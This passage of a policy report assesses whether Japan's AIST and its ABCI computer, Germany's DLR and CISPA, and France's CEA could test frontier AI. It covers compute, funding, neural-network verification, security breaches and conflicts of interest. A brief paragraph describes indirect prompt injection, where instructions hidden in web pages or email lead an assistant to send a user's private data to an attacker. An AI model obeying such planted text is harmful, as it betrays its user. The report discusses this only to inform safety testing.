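| ABCI 1.0 | August 2018 | 4,352 V100 | 0.55 exaflops |
| ABCI 2.0 | May 2021 | The same, plus 960 A100 | 0.85 exaflops |
| ABCI 3.0 | January 2025 | 6,128 H200 | 6.22 exaflops |

The government paid for the prototype and the first ABCI from the supplementary budgets of fiscal 2015 and 2016. ABCI 3.0 began with ¥36 billion from the trade ministry's economic security fund, according to the OECD's *AI Bridging Cloud Infrastructure 3.0 (ABCI 3.0)* (2026). That is about ¥5.9 million per processor. AIST's *ABCI-Q*, a separate machine for combining AI with quantum computing, has another 2,020 NVIDIA processors.

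The long gap between ABCI's second and third generations left it short of modern processors. When ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, ABCI had only 960 fairly recent processors, called A100s, and it got no more until late 2024. According to ABCI's *News* archive, managers announced in September 2023 that the A100s were congested and that they would run a promotion to get people to use the older V100s. They doubled the price of the A100s in April 2024, but the A100s were congested again by July.

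### Points, prices and a full machine

AIST owns ABCI, and its subsidiary AIST Solutions sells the service. Since 2022 companies have also been able to buy time on it through Fujitsu's cloud service (Fujitsu, 2022). Users buy points in advance. In early 2025 a point cost ¥220, and a node (a server with eight H200 processors) cost 7.5 points an hour, or about ¥206 per processor. Reserving a whole node, which guarantees access, cost 270 points a day, 50% more than the hourly rate.

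These prices are heavily subsidised. At ¥206 an hour, fees from a processor in constant use would take more than three years to cover its share of the ¥36 billion, even if electricity and staff were free.

AIST gives a discount for what it calls development acceleration use. Under ABCI's *Development Acceleration Use*, the work must concern advanced AI, and the user must be a public or non-profit body or have public money for the project. Small companies paying with their own money qualified until March 2025. Users must also let AIST publish their names, the purpose of their work and a yearly report on the results.

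About 3,000 users from industry, universities and government have used ABCI since 2018. Companies were prominent at first, and Sony and Fujitsu used it to claim world records for training speed. Public bodies now seem to dominate. ABCI's managers don't break down use by type of customer, but in August 2025 ABCI (2025) attributed a shortage of computing time mainly to unexpectedly high public-sector demand.

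The shortage came only seven months after ABCI 3.0 fully opened. From 21 August, a new group of users could buy at most 2,000 points, enough at the early-2025 rate to run one node for about 11 days. In a second notice, ABCI (2025) ended all sales of points for the fiscal year on 30 September and suggested that users try Japanese cloud companies. The machine reopened on 30 April 2026, at first only to existing users, as ABCI (2026) announced.

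A government tester who received an unreleased AI model in October 2025 would have been too late to buy computing time on ABCI. AIST might have made an exception, since earlier fee rules let it approve free use. But the discount would still have suited this kind of testing poorly, because it required the tester to publish a report, and a developer is unlikely to share a secret model on that condition.

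### Japanese models and a guide to quality

ABCI's clearest success is in Japanese language models. In July 2023 its managers started a programme to support teams building large models, and they ran a second round that August and another programme in 2024. The Tokyo company Preferred Networks trained PLaMo from scratch on ABCI. AIST and what is now the Institute of Science Tokyo produced Swallow by continual pre-training, a cheaper method in which researchers train an existing model, such as Meta's Llama, further on Japanese text. The OECD reports that Swallow did better than foreign models on Japanese tasks. By May 2025, more than 60 projects on large models were using ABCI at a discounted rate.

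Swallow is probably the more useful of the two for the state because AIST's own researchers helped to make it. They know how much data and computing such work takes and which abilities improve with more training. They have less experience of the first and most expensive stage of training, which an American company had already carried out.

AIST has also published guidelines on machine-learning quality since 2020 and revised them several times. In the *Sustainability Report* (2025), AIST's president describes them as a systematic way to manage quality in AI design and development, and says that various organisations use them. Under the guidelines, developers first decide which qualities a product needs in use, such as safety or fairness. They then check the properties that produce those qualities, including whether the training data cover the situations the product will encounter. For a camera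 that detects cracks in metal parts, they would need images of every kind of crack in both good and bad light.

This work is useful and follows naturally from AIST's role in measurement standards. It suits a product with one known purpose better than a general model that millions of people use for different things. Nobody can list every situation in which such a model will be used, so testers have to look for dangerous abilities that its makers never intended.

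ABCI's rules allow public institutions to use the machine to evaluate advanced AI. But few results of evaluations done for the government are public, and the government put its AI safety institute in a different agency, IPA.

### How ABCI compares with a commercial cluster

ABCI is large for a public machine but small compared with those of the leading AI companies. In 2025 xAI's Colossus cluster in Memphis reached about 200,000 processors, more than 30 times as many as ABCI 3.0, and companies have built larger sites since. ABCI's data centre has an electrical capacity of 6 megawatts. At the same power per processor, 200,000 processors would need almost 200 megawatts.

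Training Llama 3.1, Meta's largest model of 2024, would take the whole of ABCI 3.0 about six months with no other users. Meta reported that the training took about 3.8 × 10²⁵ calculations. ABCI 3.0 can in theory do 6.22 × 10¹⁸ a second, but large training runs usually achieve only about 40% of the maximum, so the work would take about 15 million seconds. Outside estimates suggest that the largest training runs of 2025 used more than ten times as many calculations as Llama 3.1.

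The table uses the same method for Colossus and for the smallest reservation under the new Frontier AI Development Support Program, which ABCI's *Advance Notice* (2026) sets at 32 nodes for 90 days.

| | Processors | Time to train a model like Llama 3.1 | Time for a run ten times as large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest reservation in the new scheme | 256 | About 12 years | More than 100 years |
| All of ABCI 3.0 | 6,128 | About 6 months | About 5 years |
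| Colossus, 2025 | About 200,000 | Less than a week | About 2 months |

The smallest reservation would cost about ¥145 million at 2025 point prices, after a 15% discount. It would provide roughly 2% of the computing that Llama 3.1 needed. A team could use it to build a good specialised model or adapt a large one, which is worthwhile but far from what most people would call frontier AI.

Testing a model takes far less computing than training one. Each ABCI node has eight H200 processors with about 1,100 gigabytes of memory in total, enough to run a model with 600 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) if each parameter takes up one byte. ABCI has 766 such nodes, so its users could run hundreds of copies of a large open model at once, retrain some of them to test whether their safeguards can be removed, or study what happens inside them. The nodes reach the internet only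 through gateway servers, which is a useful precaution when testing a model that might try to attack other systems. However, ABCI has thousands of outside users, which makes it poorly suited to keeping a developer's secrets.

ABCI is much less help with closed models, whose developers keep the parameters on their own servers. Researchers need little computing power to send such a model questions and record the answers. To look inside it, they need the developer's permission or a law that requires access.

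### Did the state gain independent knowledge?

Japan's trade ministry gained some ability to check companies' claims about costs, chips or performance in Japanese, because AIST has staff who have trained language models and run a large AI computer. A ministry that only bought advice would find this harder. The same staff could in principle study any open model without asking a company's permission.

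There is little evidence that the centre and ABCI have produced independent knowledge of frontier models. In 2019 the centre's research was spread over 14 teams with about five permanent researchers each, and most of it had little to do with large general-purpose models. ABCI arrived early, but most of its capacity went to other people's projects. AIST had staff and computers, but the ministry had set them up to help industry. Testing foreign models would have required a separate order and separate funding.

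The people who run ABCI are among the sharpest critics of its size. Takano and colleagues, four of them at AIST and one at its subsidiary, admitted in 2024 that ABCI could not meet demand for generative AI in time. Because commercial clouds in Japan were growing, they thought ABCI should now concentrate on start-ups and national needs, including "sovereign AI" (AI that a country can build and run without depending on foreign companies).

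*SAKURAONE* (2026), a paper about a privately run Japanese AI computer, argues that companies can struggle to get steady, predictable access to ABCI because they share it with academic users. It also argues that Japanese companies' own AI efforts are generally smaller than American ones. The paper promotes an alternative to ABCI, but the 2025 closures support its point about access.

Whether AIST is too close to industry depends on what a government wants from it. Its president, Ishimura, set out to visit 100 companies to propose joint work and had visited more than 85 by early 2025. That is a sensible use of his time if AIST's job is to make Japanese companies more competitive, but it would be worrying if AIST had to tell ministers when a company's AI model was unsafe.

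A government that wanted such a body to use a machine like ABCI would need to reserve part of it permanently for testing. A 5% share of ABCI 3.0 would be about 38 nodes, or 300 processors, and would cost roughly ¥820 million a year at the reserved price of early 2025. Some of those processors would sit idle between tests while researchers queued for the rest of the machine. That would be hard to defend in a yearly budget review, but without the reservation the testers could again find the machine full when a new model arrived.

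## What do the AI safety groups at DLR, CISPA and the CEA do?

The German Aerospace Center (DLR), the CISPA information security centre and the CEA's List institute all research how to make AI safe or secure. DLR and List mainly try to show that an AI component in a car or aircraft behaves as its designers specified. CISPA studies how attackers can make AI systems misbehave or leak data. Little of this work is about whether a general-purpose model could help someone build a weapon or attack a power grid, which is the main question for an AI safety institute.

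### Two meanings of safety

Engineers who certify a braking system start from a specification, such as the distance within which the car must stop, and then gather evidence that the system meets it under all the conditions it will encounter. This process is called assurance, and it can also be applied to an AI component if someone can write down what the component should do.

Testers of a general-purpose model have no such specification, so they set it tasks and try to get around its safeguards to see what it can do. These tests can show that a model has a dangerous ability, but they can't show that it is harmless, because the testers may have asked the wrong questions.

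A good result in one kind of test is very weak evidence of how a system would do in the other. A camera that misses one pedestrian in a thousand may be too dangerous for a car, but nobody could use it to plan a cyberattack. A chatbot that makes silly arithmetic mistakes may still be good at finding flaws in software.

### DLR's institute for cars, trains and aircraft

DLR opened its Institute for AI Safety and Security on 22 November 2022, with sites in Ulm and in Sankt Augustin, near Bonn (DLR, 2022). Its founding director, Frank Köster, had been in post since 2020 (Ruhr University Bochum, *Frank Köster appointed Professor of AI Safety and Security*). The federal government's AI strategy explicitly mentions expanding this research at DLR (DLR, *The Institute for AI Safety and Security*). Because the institute is part of DLR, the government did not have to create a new legal body for it.

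The institute has four scientific departments:

- AI Engineering works on making AI systems more resilient and cost-effective, and easier for people to work with.
- Algorithms & Hybrid Solutions develops safe and secure AI methods.
- Safety-critical Data Infrastructure studies how companies and researchers can exchange data securely.
- Execution Environments & Innovative Computing Methods protects the whole system on which an AI program runs.

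A fifth unit handles strategy, social acceptance and the transfer of results to industry. The institute concentrates on road, rail and water transport, and can use data from DLR's large research facilities. It also aims to determine when authorities could approve an AI system that keeps changing through online updates. Such systems are hard to certify because the evidence applies only to the version that engineers tested.

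One of its software projects is pyCASX, which DLR describes as a neural-network version of the ACAS Xa and ACAS Xu collision-avoidance systems that runs in the FlightGear flight simulator. ACAS Xa is meant for airliners and ACAS Xu for drones. The original systems store the best advice for each situation in a very large table. A neural network can approximate the table with much less memory, but it may give bad advice in a situation nobody checked. In the simulator, researchers can fly two aircraft towards each other and see what the network recommends.

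Another project, SCAN, uses reservoir computing to analyse complex systems. Researchers feed a signal, such as a series of sensor readings, into a network whose random connections stay fixed. The network's state reflects the signal's recent history. Training adjusts only the final layer, which turns that state into a prediction, so it takes far less computing than training the whole network.

The institute also works on privacy-enhancing technologies, according to DLR's *Safety-critical AI applications*. With federated learning, a common example, several carmakers could each train a copy of the same model on their own recordings and send only the parameter changes to a central computer, which averages them. Each company keeps its recordings, although the shared changes can still reveal something about them.

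### How the CEA proves that a network is safe

List, the CEA's institute for software and digital systems, has developed a tool called PyRAT since 2019. PyRAT tries to prove mathematically that a neural network meets a requirement for every input in a given range, including inputs that nobody has tried. Lemesle, Lehmann and Le Gall (2024), in *Neural Network Verification with PyRAT*, explain the method, which has roughly six steps:

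1. An engineer states the requirement. One for ACAS Xu concerns another aircraft that is at least 17 km away and much slower. The network's score for "clear of conflict" must then be 1,500 or less, since a low score means that the network favours that advice.
2. PyRAT represents the whole range of inputs at once. It writes each input as a central value plus an uncertain part, so a speed between 1,145 and 1,155 becomes 1,150 + 5ε, where ε can be anything from −1 to 1. The resulting set of possible values is called a zonotope.
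3. PyRAT carries this set through the network's additions and multiplications by fixed weights, which it can do without adding any error beyond rounding.
4. It then has to deal with ReLUs, units that turn negative numbers into zero and leave positive ones alone. If a unit's input is ε, PyRAT replaces the output with ε/2 + 1/4 + ε′/4, where ε′ is a new uncertain number between −1 and 1. This covers every real output, from 0 to 1, but it also includes impossible values down to −0.5.
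5. It compares the possible outputs with the requirement. Suppose the first score, 3ε₀ + 2ε₁ − 2, must never exceed the second, ε₀ + 2ε₁. Taken separately, the first could be as high as 3 and the second as low as −3, so the network looks unsafe. But the first minus the second is 2ε₀ − 2, which is never above zero, so the requirement holds.
6. If the result is still unclear, PyRAT splits the problem. It can divide the inputs into narrower ranges, or treat a ReLU's positive and negative cases separately, which removes the approximation in step 4.

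PyRAT also searches for counterexamples, so it can report that the requirement holds, that the requirement fails (with an example), that the answer is unknown or that time ran out.

Splitting greatly improves the results. Of 186 requirements for ACAS Xu, the basic method settled 17. A more precise version with splitting proved 138, found counterexamples to 47 and left one open, in about 49 minutes.

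Images are much harder for PyRAT. On a network with 2.5 million parameters, it proved for 32 of 100 small pictures that tiny changes would not alter the network's answer. It found counterexamples for 12 and reached no result for the other 56. On larger images, it produced proofs for more than 90% of the test pictures when researchers had trained the networks to be easy to verify. A carmaker can train its networks this way, but a government can't do so with a finished model it receives from a foreign company.

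*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, by Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), ranks PyRAT third of seven tools. PyRAT had come second the year before. The competition gives 10 points for a correct answer, none for "unknown" and minus 150 for a wrong one. A body that advises ministers on AI could usefully weigh mistakes the same way, because a confident mistake can do far more harm than admitting that nobody knows.

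Industry already uses PyRAT. List applied it to large image-recognition networks in industrial projects through Confiance.ai, a French programme for trustworthy AI. List also helped Airbus develop a collision-avoidance system that uses a neural network in situations where PyRAT has verified the network's behaviour. Technip Energies used PyRAT to check a network that detects broken mooring lines on offshore platforms. List also connects PyRAT to CAISAR, an open-source platform for evaluating AI.

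PyRAT's code is closed, which is a drawback for a tool whose results people are supposed to trust, though academics can get a free licence. An outside test offers some reassurance, since PyRAT was one of only two tools assessed as correct on a set of problems designed to expose false proofs.

### The CEA, Inria and generative AI

The CEA's List institute does some of the software research that Hcéres judged good but behind Inria's. Inria also takes part in France's AI safety institute. Only one of Inria's roughly 230 project teams is joint with the CEA: Mind, at the NeuroSpin brain-imaging centre. The CEA and Inria also work together in some national research programmes, including ones on AI and cryptography.

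The state has made the CEA and Inria each responsible for a national programme agency that allocates research money. The CEA's agency covers components, systems and digital infrastructure, while Inria's covers software, algorithms and their uses. This division makes more sense for chips than for AI, which depends on chips, software and large computers together. Hcéres advised the two organisations' top managers to hold regular talks, and told the CEA to stop treating microelectronics and software as one "digital" subject.

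Hcéres also found the CEA cautious about generative AI. The CEA had long used older AI methods, and at the end of 2023 it began testing generative AI in its support services. Hcéres thought some caution was reasonable but worried that the CEA would fall behind. It suspected that researchers with long experience of supercomputing and predictive AI might underestimate the newer technology. It urged the CEA to bring in outside experts promptly and work out how generative AI would change its research.

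This criticism is mostly about how the CEA uses generative AI, so it does not show that List's verification work is out of date. But researchers who rarely use the newest models will be slow to notice what those models can do. A government that wanted the CEA to test frontier AI would have to hire people who work with such models every day, and Hcéres says the CEA already struggles to recruit in this field.

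### CISPA's rise from a university centre

CISPA began in October 2011 as a competence centre for IT security at Saarland University, according to European Job Days' *CISPA*. It started with federal project money, became a company at the end of 2017 and joined Helmholtz on 1 January 2019. Building a research group good enough to deserve permanent funding took most of those seven years, and the move from company to member took only about one.

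CISPA had about 200 researchers when it joined the Helmholtz Association. The association's *Helmholtz adds 19th member Center* projected up to 800 employees at full capacity, and another Helmholtz page said CISPA would reach full capacity around 2026. CISPA has since given its target as 1,000. It seems to have been well short of that in 2023, when its joint public grant was €40.4 million. At Helmholtz's overall ratio of employees to grant money, it would have had just under 500 employees.

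By June 2025, CISPA's researchers had published 1,030 conference papers, 528 of them at top-category conferences, and had won 17 European Research Council grants. Reviewers rated the centre "outstanding" in its first full evaluation, according to idw.

CISPA's work on attacks against AI includes membership inference, in which an attacker tries to find out whether a particular person's data was used to train a model. Models are often more confident about examples from their training data. The attacker trains a similar model on their own data and measures how its confidence differs between examples it was trained on and other examples. They then give the real model a patient's record and check whether its confidence suggests that the record was in the training data. If a hospital trained the model only on people with a certain disease, learning that a patient's record was used reveals their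 diagnosis. Researchers can use the same attack to test whether a privacy technique such as federated learning protects people.

In 2023, CISPA researchers also helped to describe indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or email. An AI assistant that reads the text may follow those instructions instead of its user's, for example by sending the user's private data to the attacker. The danger grows as companies give assistants access to email, files and payments.

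### A security centre with poor security

In June 2026, the newspaper Handelsblatt reported that CISPA's close cooperation with researchers from China could have let sensitive knowledge about AI and cybersecurity reach the Chinese state. CISPA's owners, the federal government and Saarland, suspended its founding director, Michael Backes, and ordered a special audit. Rhein-Zeitung's *Zu viel Nähe zu China?* reports that they also paused all projects with Chinese partners.

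KPMG's auditors found that CISPA had not adequately protected data and trade secrets. They could neither confirm nor rule out a leak because CISPA's records were too poor, but access to its research network had made one possible at any time. Rhein-Zeitung's *Prüfer* also reported that the auditors criticised managers for neglecting export controls and research security. These findings are much stronger evidence of a problem than the Chinese origin of many researchers, which the press covered prominently.

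Backes rejected the allegations. According to taz's *Verdacht auf Wissenschaftsspionage*, he said that Germany had long lacked a clear political line on China and that CISPA had always been careful. He left by mutual agreement in September.

The governments that owned CISPA were slow to act. According to a Handelsblatt report carried by Head Topics, *Cispa-Skandal kostet Steuerzahler Millionen Euro*, the owners and supervisory board first asked for a research security strategy in summer 2024. Managers did not deliver one until June 2026, although the security agencies had warned again in autumn 2025. The federal research ministry now plans to go back to filling its supervisory board seat itself.

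An AI developer would want proof that all this had changed before sharing an unreleased model with CISPA. The scientific reviewers were probably right about the quality of its research, but a research evaluation does not cover who can get into the network. A testing body would need separate security inspectors with the power to stop work when they find a serious fault.

### How much of this work concerns general-purpose models?

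DLR's list of research areas contains nothing on the dangerous abilities of general-purpose models. Its 2026 job advertisement, *Scientific employee (f/m/x)*, was for a post on the cyber resilience of AI-based robots, which also fits its work on safe components.

List's published uses of PyRAT are also about components. List has started work on transformers, the type of network behind today's chatbots, but their size is a serious obstacle. A model with 600 billion parameters is 240,000 times as large as the image network on which PyRAT left more than half the questions unresolved.

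A much faster computer would not solve the main problem, because nobody can write the requirement. "The score must be 1,500 or less" is a condition on a number, whereas meeting the requirement "The model must not help anyone make a weapon" depends on what an answer means, what the user already knows and what the user does next. Applying AIST's guidelines on machine-learning quality to general models raises a similar difficulty.

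CISPA comes closest to testing frontier models, because its researchers study how to get around the safeguards of real chatbots. This is an essential part of such testing, since a safeguard that an attacker can remove in an afternoon offers little protection. Testers then have to find out what the model can do without its safeguards. CISPA's security experts could judge how well it can hack, but they would need biologists and chemists to judge whether its advice on a pathogen or a nerve agent would work.

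## Can one laboratory serve the state, work for industry and publish openly?

The CEA, the Helmholtz centres and AIST all work for the state, work for companies and do open research. Secret state work seems fairly easy to combine with open research, because the CEA can give its weapons programme separate sites and a separate budget. Work for companies causes more trouble when the laboratory also has to judge them. A body that tested frontier AI would have this problem, because the firms it judged would be the ones most likely to pay for its research.

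### Where the money comes from

The table uses the CEA's accounts, the Helmholtz Association's annual figures and AIST's budget.

| | CEA, civil (2025) | CEA, defence (2025) | Helmholtz (2024) | AIST (year to March 2026, planned) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total | €3,583 million | €2,986 million | €6,190 million | ¥149.7 billion |
| State grant | 37% | 97% | 52% | 66% |
| Outside income | 37% | 1% | 36% | 34% |
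| Other | 26%, mostly for dismantling nuclear sites | 2% | 12%, special financing | None |

The Helmholtz Association's budget page lists government money at about 70% and third-party funds at about 36%, which adds up to 106%. Some third-party money also comes from governments, so it is probably included in both figures. The shares in the table total 100%.

Two special payments for the Jules Horowitz reactor raised the CEA's outside income in 2025. A tax on nuclear installations provided €240 million and EDF paid €85 million. Without these two payments, outside income would have been about 31% of civil resources.

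AIST expected ¥28.2 billion from commissioned research and ¥22.0 billion from other sources, such as joint research with companies and patent licences.

Companies paid the CEA about €429 million in 2025. Nearly all of it went to the civil side, where it made up 11 or 12% of resources. Helmholtz received €201 million from business, about 3% of its budget. At AIST, private money was roughly 9% of the total in 2021.

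Nuclear companies supplied almost half of the CEA's industrial income and microelectronics companies about a quarter. Digital companies paid only €16.4 million. Hcéres advised the CEA to find a wider range of industrial partners, particularly in digital technology and health. That is reasonable advice for a technology laboratory, but if the CEA also tested AI models for the government, following the advice could make customers of some companies whose models it tested.

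Public money can create conflicts of interest too. The CEA runs programme agencies that distribute research funds, and its own laboratories can compete for them. Hcéres told the CEA to take the greatest care to make the agencies' procedures clear and to be open about who receives money.

### How the CEA keeps weapons research apart

The CEA's military applications division has five centres of its own. The civil divisions work mainly at the other four: Paris-Saclay, Grenoble, Cadarache and Marcoule. Most visitors to a civil laboratory therefore never come near classified weapons work.

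The CEA's civil and defence sides also have separate accounts. Defence finished 2024 with a shortfall of €47 million, and the CEA deducted that sum from defence resources in 2025, although the civil side had a surplus. Each side has its own support staff, who make up more than a quarter of its workforce. Keeping the two sides apart probably causes some duplication.

But the separation is incomplete. In 2025, 355 of the civil side's 12,013 permanent staff worked for defence. The civil side spent a net €106 million on defence programmes, up from €64 million the year before. Military programmes can therefore use civil laboratories' skills without moving those laboratories to the military side.

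A CEA physicist who moves from Grenoble to a weapons centre keeps the same employer, but French secrecy rules require a personal security clearance and a specific need to see each classified document. Moving back involves less paperwork, but the physicist remains bound to secrecy and may be able to publish little of several years' work.

At Bruyères-le-Châtel, the CEA's military division runs classified supercomputers that simulate nuclear weapons. It also runs a separate computing centre for university researchers and companies. Engineers can apply what they learn about running large machines in both places, while the weapons data stay on the classified machines.

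Separating military from civil work causes the most difficulty in evaluation. Hcéres doesn't evaluate the CEA's military division or the work that civil laboratories do for it. Its favourable verdict on the CEA therefore applies to only part of the organisation. An AI body with a classified section would need outside reviewers with security clearance. Otherwise, the public would have to trust that section based on the body's open work.

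The CEA's model would be harder to apply to AI. Few open physics papers need warhead data, so separating weapons work from open research does little harm to either. In AI testing, a new way around a model's safeguards could make an excellent conference paper and also be a serious danger until the developer fixes it. Managers would have to decide case by case which findings to keep secret and for how long, rather than rely on putting secret and open work in separate buildings.

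### Germany's civil clauses

Germany has often tried to separate civil and military research by restricting what an institution may do. A civil clause (*Zivilklausel*) commits a university or laboratory to research for peaceful purposes. Some institutions adopted such clauses themselves, and some German states wrote them into law.

Combining these roles proved awkward at Karlsruhe. Its nuclear research centre had always worked under a commitment to peaceful purposes. When the centre merged with the university in 2009, the state's KIT law kept that commitment for the national research centre's tasks but did not extend it to the university's. Nearly two-thirds of the students who voted in a ballot that year wanted the clause to cover the whole institution, but the state did not agree.

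A professor at KIT could accept a defence contract as a university researcher but not as part of the national laboratory, even if the work took place in the same building. This rule was workable while KIT assigned staff and equipment to either the university or the laboratory. It presumably became harder to apply once the state removed much of that division in 2023.

Not every Helmholtz centre has such a restriction. DLR has long done defence research funded by the defence ministry. Several Fraunhofer institutes have too, and their contract model suits this kind of work.

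Since Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, German research policy has moved towards closer cooperation with the armed forces. In a 2024 paper on research security, the federal research ministry questioned the strict separation of civil and military research and called for a debate about civil clauses. That summer, Bavaria passed a law that forbids its universities to limit their research to civil uses. In 2025, the new federal coalition promised to remove obstacles to research with both civil and military applications.

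Supporters of civil clauses argue that scientists should be able to refuse work on weapons and that a public commitment protects them from pressure. I think this argument supports an individual right to refuse better than it supports a rule covering thousands of people.

A civil clause would also be a poor safeguard for an AI testing body. If its researchers found that a model could write working attacks on a power station's software, they could warn the operator, but the armed forces could use the same finding against another country. The clause would not prevent this, because the researchers' purpose was peaceful. Rules about who may receive the details would matter more.

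### AIST wants nearly seven times as much from companies

AIST plans to depend much more on industry. Its 2021 budget was about ¥110 billion, with private money, competitive public funding and the operating grant in a ratio of 1:3:7. By March 2032, it wants a budget of about ¥200 billion, split equally among the three sources. Private money would have to grow from roughly ¥10 billion to ¥67 billion, or about 21% a year for ten years.

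AIST's operating grant in the budget for the year to March 2026 was ¥98.5 billion. To reach equal thirds of ¥200 billion, or about ¥67 billion each, AIST would need a much smaller grant as well as more money from companies. A ministry looking for savings might find it easier to cut the grant than to increase company funding.

AIST created the subsidiary AIST Solutions because it lacked people who could market its research. The company looks for businesses with a technical problem and proposes joint research with AIST's laboratories. It also handles licences, supports start-ups and sells time on the ABCI supercomputer. AIST wants to reinvest the profits in research.

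One of AIST's joint projects made hydrogen from sewage sludge. AIST understood the basic technology, and its industrial partner knew how to build a plant. They worked through a Cooperative Research Laboratory, a unit inside AIST that a company helps fund. A sewage works in Kagoshima Prefecture was due to start using the system in the year ending March 2026.

The AIST group had 718 joint research contracts with companies in the year to March 2025. It raised about ¥44.2 billion from outside sources, including public money, and earned ¥1.03 billion from patents and other intellectual property. Its published revenue charts combine AIST and AIST Solutions, so they do not show how much the subsidiary earns. Licences seem unlikely to contribute much towards the 2032 target, given how little intellectual property earns now. Most of the growth would have to come from joint research, which also takes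 up researchers' time.

Haruhiko Obara, AIST's chief technology officer, says that about 30% of research resources go to bringing technology into use, 50% to projects and 20% to basic research. Kazuya Masu, who heads AIST's centre for quantum technology and AI, argues that researchers still need time to write papers, because the research behind them supports the commercial work. He is right, but income from companies is much easier to measure against a target than time for basic research. If AIST falls short of its income target, managers will be tempted to take time from basic research.

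### A leak from inside AIST

In June 2023, police in Tokyo arrested a senior AIST researcher on suspicion of passing data to a Chinese company. According to Chemistry World, he had worked at AIST for more than 20 years while serving as a professor at the Beijing Institute of Technology.

The data described an efficient way to make an insulating gas that does less damage to the climate than the usual one. According to the Tokyo District Court's judgment in the AIST case, the researcher emailed the method to a Beijing company in April 2018. He had founded the company, and his wife was its legal representative. A week later, the company applied for a Chinese patent on a method with the same first step.

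Two colleagues he had brought into AIST did the experiments. His lawyers claimed the work had taken place in China. But some results in the leaked file matched data from an AIST instrument to two decimal places, which would be extremely unlikely if the results came from another experiment.

The lawyers also argued that AIST could not have kept the method secret because it did not know the research existed. The judges disagreed. Under AIST's rules, results that staff produce in their work belong to AIST from the moment they exist, and staff must keep them confidential until AIST approves their release. On 25 February 2025, the court sentenced the defendant to two and a half years in prison, suspended for four years, and fined him ¥2 million.

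AIST's rules treat publication as an exception to secrecy. This protects the public's investment, but it could slow a body whose researchers need to publish quickly. An AI institute could adopt the same rule with a deadline, so that researchers could release a paper if managers had not objected within, say, three weeks.

AIST did not learn of the leak until about mid-2022, four years after the email. It then set up an economic security office, banned external storage devices and introduced monitoring. After the arrest, it announced closer monitoring, stricter checks on new staff and visitors, tighter limits on access to sensitive areas and data, special training, and a review by outside experts. In July 2025, it gave its new research security division responsibility for risk management as well.

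Not all of these measures fit the case. AIST's building already required an identity card, and the researcher's computer and email account required passwords, but he had permission to use all three. A ban on storage devices would not have stopped an email. Better checks on recruits would not have caught someone who joined in 2002, although they might have raised questions about his two colleagues.

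Checks on outside work would have been more useful. AIST found that he had held several outside jobs without permission. The Chinese patent application named him as an inventor, and such applications normally become public after about 18 months, so a routine patent search might have exposed the connection by the end of 2019.

The judges worried that cases like this could damage confidence in employing skilled foreigners. An AI body would have to recruit internationally. If it suspected people because of their nationality, it would drive away good candidates and miss a local researcher with a secret company. It should ask everyone the same questions about outside jobs, shares and family businesses, and check the answers.

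### When the customer's product is under test

Suppose an AI testing body has a budget of €30 million and follows AIST's plan to get a third of it from companies. One developer pays €4 million a year for joint research, enough to fund about 25 jobs. The testers then find that the developer's new model is good at attacking computer networks. The developer disputes the result and asks for another six weeks before publication, just as the research contract is due for renewal.

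This can affect the result even if nobody offers a bribe. The director may honestly believe that more testing is sensible, and the testers know whose jobs are at risk. Even if they publish on time, outsiders have a reason to doubt any favourable report about the same developer.

Several safeguards would help, but each leaves a gap.

| Safeguard | What it would prevent | What could still go wrong |
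|---|---|---|
| No research contracts with developers whose models the body tests | Pressure over renewals | Developers offer free computing or model access instead |
| A compulsory levy on developers | Loss of income after a critical report | Developers lobby ministers to lower the levy |
| A testing unit with its own budget and staff | Commercial staff softening a test to please a client | The head of the whole body still wants the client's money |
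| Declarations of outside interests, and a waiting period before joining a tested company | Hidden jobs and quick rewards | People conceal interests, and good candidates refuse the terms |
| A fixed date for publication | Repeated delays | The developer calls an embarrassing finding a trade secret |

The levy has a partial precedent in the tax that helped pay for the Jules Horowitz reactor. A nuclear operator cannot stop paying a tax because it dislikes the CEA's research. EDF separately made an exceptional contribution of €85 million, but such contributions are a much less dependable source of money for anyone who might have to criticise EDF.

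A separate testing unit would achieve less than it appears to if the rest of the organisation kept an income target like AIST's. The CEA's separation of civil and military work has an advantage here. The state pays for almost all the defence work, so no commercial customer can threaten the budget for that work.

The last safeguard in the table needs an independent decision-maker. Developers should be able to correct mistakes and protect real secrets, such as a model's design. But if they could also decide what counted as a secret, they could remove the main conclusion. A judge or a small independent panel could settle disputes over secrecy within a few days.

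Even all five safeguards would not be enough if developers could choose whether to provide their models. A company that could not cut the testers' budget could still refuse them its next model, or withhold it until the day before release. The testing body would need a legal right of access, with penalties for refusal. The government could also put pressure on the body, especially if the same ministry were trying to build up a national AI industry.

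France has dealt with a similar conflict in nuclear safety. Until the early 2000s, the country's main institute of nuclear safety experts was part of the CEA, which ran its own reactors. The government made the institute independent and, in 2025, merged most of it into the nuclear safety authority, now called ASNR. The institute's radiation badge service, with about 35 staff, went to the CEA instead. If the authority had taken over the service, it would have been selling badges to organisations it inspected.

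ASNR still paid the CEA €22.1 million in 2025, despite being independent of it. An AI testing body could likewise pay a large laboratory for computers or specialist research while keeping its own testers and deciding for itself what to publish. It would have to check whether that laboratory also worked for the developer under test.

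## Can these bodies pay enough to hire frontier AI experts?

An AI testing body needs its own staff to judge companies independently, but the best candidates can usually earn far more at those companies. If salary were the only factor, the CEA, the Helmholtz centres and AIST would lose most of them. Britain's AI Security Institute has hired good people for well under what companies pay. But it pays much more than a Helmholtz centre or AIST, and two of its leading scientists have since left their posts.

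### What a researcher would earn

The table gives yearly gross pay, excluding shares and employers' pension contributions. The conversions use €1.15 to the pound, $1.33 to the pound and a rounded ¥180 to the euro.

| | New doctoral graduate | Senior researcher | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| CEA | No comparable figure | No comparable figure | |
| Helmholtz centre | Roughly €62,000–€70,000 | Up to about €100,000 | 2026 |
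| AIST | About ¥5.2 million (€29,000) | ¥6.9–14.4 million (€38,000–€80,000) | Year to March 2026 |
| AI Security Institute (UK) | £65,000–£75,000 (€75,000–€86,000) | £105,000–£145,000 (€121,000–€167,000) | September 2026 |
| OpenAI | No comparable figure | $295,000–$445,000 (€255,000–€385,000) | May 2026 |

The Helmholtz figures are for grades 13 and 15 of the public pay scale. AIST's starting figure assumes a yearly bonus of about four and a half months' pay, in line with the civil service. The British figures come from the AI Security Institute's *Misuse Red Team* job advert, and the first column uses the lowest of the advert's five pay levels.

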